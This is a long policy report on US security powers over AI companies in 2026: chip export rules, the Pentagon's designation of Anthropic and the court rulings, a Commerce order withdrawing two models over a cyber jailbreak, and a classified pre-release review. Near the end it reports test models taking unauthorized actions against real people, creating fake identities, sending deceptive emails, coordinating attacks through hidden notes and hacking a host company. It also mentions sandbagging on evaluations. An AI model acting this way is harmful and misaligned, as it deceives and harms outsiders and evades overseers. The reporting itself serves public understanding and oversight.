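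The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak number of operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that the total counts chips across linked data centers and that the duty also applies if an existing data center later takes on Chinese customers. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

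The public may comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule began to bind companies. Advance notice could have led Chinese companies to rush into new contracts, so the speed has some justification. But the speed also meant that data center operators could not publicly scrutinize the threshold before it took effect.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." ECRA gives the leading role to the commerce secretary, but this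 departure would be hard to challenge because the APA does not apply.

### What the chip controls achieved and cost

Supporters can point to a shortage of chips in China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia's worldwide output was many times larger. Related controls on chipmaking machines help explain why Huawei could not make more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

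Critics of the chip limits also cite DeepSeek as a main piece of evidence. The company reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and the model came close to the best American ones of the time. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, and BIS banned its sale to China in 2023. The episode can support either stricter limits or none, but it shows that a chip shortage did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong model.

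Smuggling has weakened the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These figures are very uncertain, but if the middle one is about right, smuggled chips added substantially to what China could make itself.

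American companies have borne much of the cost of export controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after BIS told it in April 2025 that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that US suppliers had lost a total of about $130 billion in stock market value after their Chinese customers came under export controls of all kinds. They also found that the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

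Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang has an interest in selling more chips. The controls were also partly meant to reduce the American share, so the decline counts against them only to the extent that Chinese suppliers filled the gap.

The controls probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and raised its price, which slows training and limits how many users a model can serve. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they kept China from building advanced models. The policy is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without it, and because the terms have changed too often for any version to show its full effect.

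### Where security powers fall short

Security powers work best when there is a foreign buyer to refuse or a shipment to stop, and are much less suited to making a developer take care throughout a model's life. An export license can carry conditions, and the January 2025 rule would have imposed continuing security obligations on data centers that wanted easier access to chips. But these duties apply only to those who need a license. The Defense Production Act let the government demand safety test results, but a power to collect information does not require a developer to fix the problems the tests reveal.

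Some harms have no foreign link. Suppose an American hospital uses an American model, running on American servers, and the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug for some patients. Nothing has left the country, so there is no export to license. There is also no foreign threat to justify declaring an emergency, and no plausible defense need. The government could stop buying the model for its own hospitals, but private hospitals could keep using it. An ordinary medical or consumer regulator could require testing, incident reports and a recall, if Congress has given it the authority.

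Security powers are also a poor way to build industry-wide standards. A letter to one company puts no duty on its rivals, and they cannot learn from a letter they have never seen. Rozenshtein calls the June 2026 letter "standardless" and argues that if the federal government wants to control frontier models, Congress should write a framework with a defined process. Public comments slow ordinary regulation, but they are also how an agency finds out that its threshold is too low.

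## What happened when the US government used security powers against an AI company?

In 2026 the Trump administration used two security powers against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from defense contracts as a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The exclusion led to two conflicting court rulings and a detailed public record. Most of what outsiders know about the June order comes from Anthropic.

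### A dispute over two contract terms

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for defense customers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

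In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its own restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The best argument for the clause is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not add prohibitions of its own. A commander who relies on Claude can't stop to negotiate with the company during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call it in real time to ask for exceptions. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write the clause into every contract for AI services.

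Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. A promise to obey the law could not settle the second objection, because Amodei thought the law was out of date. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

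On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national defense and the second as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

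### The supply-chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

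The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, the first business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. He relied on two statutes. The older one, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to government purchases more widely and covers the risk of sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the contract rules under the older statute apply only to work on covered defense contracts. Contractors could still do other business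 with Anthropic, despite what Hegseth's post said.

Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban and the designation under the 2010 statute on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while the cases continued.

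### Two courts disagree

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. The D.C. Circuit appeals court decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25 by two votes to one.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010, national security systems | 2018, government supply chains |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
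| Evidence of a risk | No sound basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to reply first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Outcome | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain stands |

Part of the conflict comes from the statutes. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms would give it an "operational veto" and thus made it a supply-chain risk. Lin answered that the 2010 statute is about covert acts, such as hidden code, not open insistence on a contract term. The 2018 act does not require an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas meant a change that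 would stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the act's definition. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

The courts also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's prediction. The fear of manipulation has some basis, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Lin's order discusses one such episode in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using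 the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

But other developers' models are just as opaque, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than those models. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. It cited Anthropic's press statements and the fact that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

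The timing gives some support to both accounts of the motive. The two limits had applied for about two years without any recorded supply-chain concern, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. These facts favor Lin's view that the designation punished speech. But Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the clause. Officials may have been angry about both the refusal and the publicity. If so, the legal question is whether they would have made the designation had Anthropic refused quietly.

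On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists supporters of a rehearing, including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive. The request was still pending in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work.

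### The June export-control letter

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed online.

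This wording comes from Anthropic, which received the letter. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* cites only Anthropic's statement and marks it as unofficial. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not publish its legal basis at the time, but Rozenshtein thought the letter was most likely an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

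Whether the law supports the order depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controls on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, because the rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
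- **Dangerous output, such as help with a cyberattack.** Some of this may count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.
- **Any use of the running model.** It is far from clear that this counts as an export, and the November 2026 rule on data centers did not settle the point.

The government's technical concern was a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

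David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a very different account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

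Independent testers could resolve much of this disagreement by trying the same technique on Fable and its rivals. They would also need to check whether the technique worked on other code, since a jailbroken model that finds old flaws in one program may find new ones in another.

The conditions for restoring the models were also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could do little to speed that up. Sacks's account implies a different condition, that Anthropic repair its safeguards, which the company could work on itself. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access. Rozenshtein saw signs that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long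 ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering the public a successor, Fable 5.2.

### Was the letter justified?

One argument for the letter is that the government had to act quickly. If a jailbreak gives ordinary users of a public model the skills of an expert attacker, a hostile government or criminal group can exploit it the same day, and an ordinary rule would have come months too late. Leaving the details out of the letter also made it less likely that others would learn the technique.

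Officials also had few alternatives. No agency had a general power to stop a dangerous release, and the White House's new previews were voluntary. The official cited by Axios said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. A mistaken order would deprive users of the service for some weeks, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital network. If Sacks described the jailbreak correctly, this is a strong argument for acting before the dispute is settled.

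Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this form of oversight arbitrary. The order was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, so other developers could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. This testing shows that Anthropic took care, though testers can miss a serious flaw.

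The focus on foreigners is hard to reconcile with the stated danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, yet the letter's terms would have let Americans keep using the model. Transformer argues that officials wanted Fable offline for everyone and used export law because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The official's remark about keeping the model locked down fits that reading. If Transformer is right, the government used a power over exports to carry out a domestic recall, which Congress had never authorized.

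Anthropic supports giving the government such a power. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the letter, the company repeated that it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic has an interest in this position, since a large developer can afford a formal review more easily than a small rival can. Even so, the remaining disagreement is over what the government must prove, and to whom, before it stops a release.

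### Evidence, notice, equal treatment and remedy

The supply-chain case shows how much a security claim can change when someone outside the agency examines it. On March 17 Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before use. In a second declaration on March 24, Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked before acting. The correction did not decide the whole dispute, because the appeals court still found enough evidence without the shutdown claim.

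The Pentagon also skipped several of the 2010 statute's checks. The statute requires a finding that milder measures would not work, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had included only a standard sentence on this. The letters to Congress omitted the required discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

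Nobody disputes the basic dates on which Anthropic received notice. It learned of the formal designation on March 4. In its appeal, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive the document setting out the determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. The government may sometimes act first and explain later, as when it freezes a terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is hard to see why it could not wait a few days for a reply. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit required the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to respond even to Hesai, a company it had listed as a "Chinese military company". The government has a stronger case that the June letter was urgent, but officials could still have given Anthropic written technical evidence soon afterward without publishing it.

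The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was also unusual. Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that the government had previously applied the security-risk label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. That is a good reason to buy from them, but the Pentagon could have done so without labeling Anthropic a security risk. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the designation with simply winding down the relationship. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests that parts of the government did not share the Pentagon's distrust.

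Anthropic was again the only target in June. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Hegseth welcomed the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. These facts make retaliation plausible but do not prove it. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and a jailbreak as serious as Sacks described would have called for action regardless of which company made the model.

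Suing helped Anthropic only partly. It won a temporary order in San Francisco 17 days later, but the designation under the 2018 act stayed in force throughout. Even a complete victory would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, because Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American firms could also be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

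A lawsuit over the June letter would have been harder still, since export control law leaves courts little to review. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which it could do because the government also wanted a settlement. A small developer with one product might have gone out of business while it waited. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Such checks might let a developer keep serving its American customers after a similar order, but customers abroad would still suddenly lose access.

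## Can secret government testing work alongside public rules?

The June letter to Anthropic was an emergency order to one company. Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed an order for a more permanent arrangement, in which developers voluntarily let the government test their most capable models before release. The tests are classified, but the rules for them can still be public, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and keep the questions secret. By December 2026, however, the United States had not published the rules for the review or the threshold that makes a model subject to it.

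### What the models could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and offered it to defenders through Project Glasswing. It was also the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the effect on a White House that had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to Anthropic.

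In July the institute ran cybersecurity tests on two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave them internet access and turned off key filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced these actions to a few connected behaviors but does not fully understand why the models went after real targets. Because the filters were off, the count doesn't show how often a public version would do the same.

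The most striking result came on December 1, when the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

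The test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, but an attacker using the public version would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Nobody was defending the test network, while an alert security team at a company might notice the intrusion and stop it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result doesn't mean that anyone with $168 can break into a well-run company. But only eight months had passed since a model first beat the institute's weakly defended network, which is a short time for any government to write rules.

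OpenAI had already reached a similar judgment about its own model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

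The government was already testing frontier models. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic under publicly announced agreements. On May 5, 2026, Commerce added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Tillipman (2026) notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

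White House officials wanted something more formal but disagreed about how far to go. Some favored giving the government first access to new models but no power to block their release. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) describes a draft order from May that would have asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. It would also have asked them to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

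Trump never signed that draft. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony and canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Tillipman, the loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Opponents also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window.

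The cut mattered to companies that release a new model every few months, since a 90-day wait could use up much of their lead over rivals. The shorter wait also left less time for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the final scheme, including a review too short to find the dangers, developers who decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

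### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting White House advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The process measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not cross the threshold.

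Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies for the label. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The aim is to let operators of power grids, banks and similar systems find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool.

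The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give partners its model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, and the public would get it only after the partners had used it for a while. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public release could come well over 30 days after the government gets the model.

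Tillipman points out that nothing in the order requires the NSA director to wait for a developer's request, so the government could label a model whose developer never volunteered. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and under its closing clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order. Tillipman describes the label as a warning about risk, which buyers should not mistake for approval.

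Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for a license, but the clause doesn't prevent them from using other laws, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later thus didn't contradict the text, whatever developers had understood "voluntary" to mean.

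### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and showed it to selected companies on August 4. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The administration did not publish the framework or let the companies scan or photograph it. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from anonymous people who were in the meetings or heard about them.

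According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. A month later, a source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be precise, but a developer that hasn't seen it can't use it to plan a release.

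Several officials carry out the review, rather than a single agency. During the review, companies store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. These precautions protect the model from theft. They also restrict how a company can use a dangerous model internally before its release, an issue many earlier proposals overlooked.

The restrictions probably come too late, though, because officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. OpenAI's worst incident of the year began long before that stage. In early May, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later used it to share attack methods and divide up work. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.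 Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins during their own safety tests. Axios reports that the framework has no process for telling the public about such incidents.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. This excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review could never have covered them. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said the framework was never the right tool for those models and that limiting their use in the United States was a separate fight.

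Leaving out American open models is harder to justify. If a developer released one with Astra's cyber skills, users could remove its safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. Open developers are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

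The government has not said who the trusted partners are or whether they include allied governments. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know who had access to it.

### Is the review a license in practice?

De facto licensing is a formally voluntary review that works in practice as a permission developers must obtain. The best evidence for it is the release of GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

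OpenAI agreed to stagger the model's release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at about 20 organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

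OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want such access controls to become the "long-term default". It also knew that a dispute with the government could hurt a company, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from defense work in March and the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that all of them together did. It calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

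Tillipman, who studies government contracting, expects the pressure to submit models for review to come mainly from government purchasing. Federal agencies generally can't test a frontier model themselves, so they will value the government's review when choosing what to buy. Suppose two companies bid to run an agency's help desk, and the agency gives a better technical score to the one whose model was reviewed. The other company then has a reason to volunteer for review, even though no rule requires it. The agency can later make review a minimum condition for bidders, and contractors can demand the same of their suppliers, so a developer could face the requirement without ever signing a federal contract.

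Tillipman's forecast is plausible because FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud computing, followed a similar path. It started as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition for selling them cloud services, and later entered federal law. But FedRAMP's requirements were public, so companies could work toward them. A similar rule for AI models could rest on a threshold that most bidders have never seen.

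Some of the sharpest critics want less regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A formal license can at least come with criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Without them, favoritism is hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House secretly giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

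The administration's defenders can reasonably reply that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for staying out. The largest developers commented on a draft of the framework, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, which Altman said "gets the balance right". They had their own reasons, since a company that joins early can help write the terms and argue that compulsory rules are unnecessary. Still, GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks, which is a small delay to accept if the checks prevented a serious attack. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model.

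If a developer turned down the review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences, the scheme would look voluntary. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The GPT-5.6 release worked much like a license, because the government approved the first customers and OpenAI waited for its agreement before launching to everyone else. It is impossible to judge whether the August framework has made this arrangement normal without knowing which developers, if any, have declined the review and what happened to them.

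### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secret tests is strong. Publishing the prompts and attack methods would help attackers and let developers train their models on them. Because the label brings extra handling and delay, a developer might even want its model to do badly on the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Tillipman, though critical of the order, considers confidential testing defensible for these reasons. Companies also need assurance that their secrets will be safe, because a federal collection of details about unreleased models would attract spies.

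Secret testing does not require secret rules. The government could announce, for example, that it will label any model that can take over a hardened network without human help in half its attempts. Developers would know what to expect, and attackers would learn nothing about the network. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and the choice of partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark asserts the government's discretion over what to publish but gives no security reason for withholding the framework.

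The secrecy also favors the companies that attended the meetings. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that a company left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join a framework it has not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both the left and right want the framework published. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

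Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can publish results without giving away its tests. Its December report disclosed the success rate, the cost and the setup error, so readers can discount the result accordingly. The United States moved in the opposite direction. A week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tillipman cites. Testing continued without public reports. Tillipman prefers public standards with a classified annex.

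### The September accord and the task force

After the summer's break-ins, the administration turned to how companies control their models internally. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that prescribes "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators are to examine each company, and independent board members are to oversee it.

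Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. However, the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

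On October 4 Trump named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, so the task force includes an ordinary regulator even though an intelligence official leads it.

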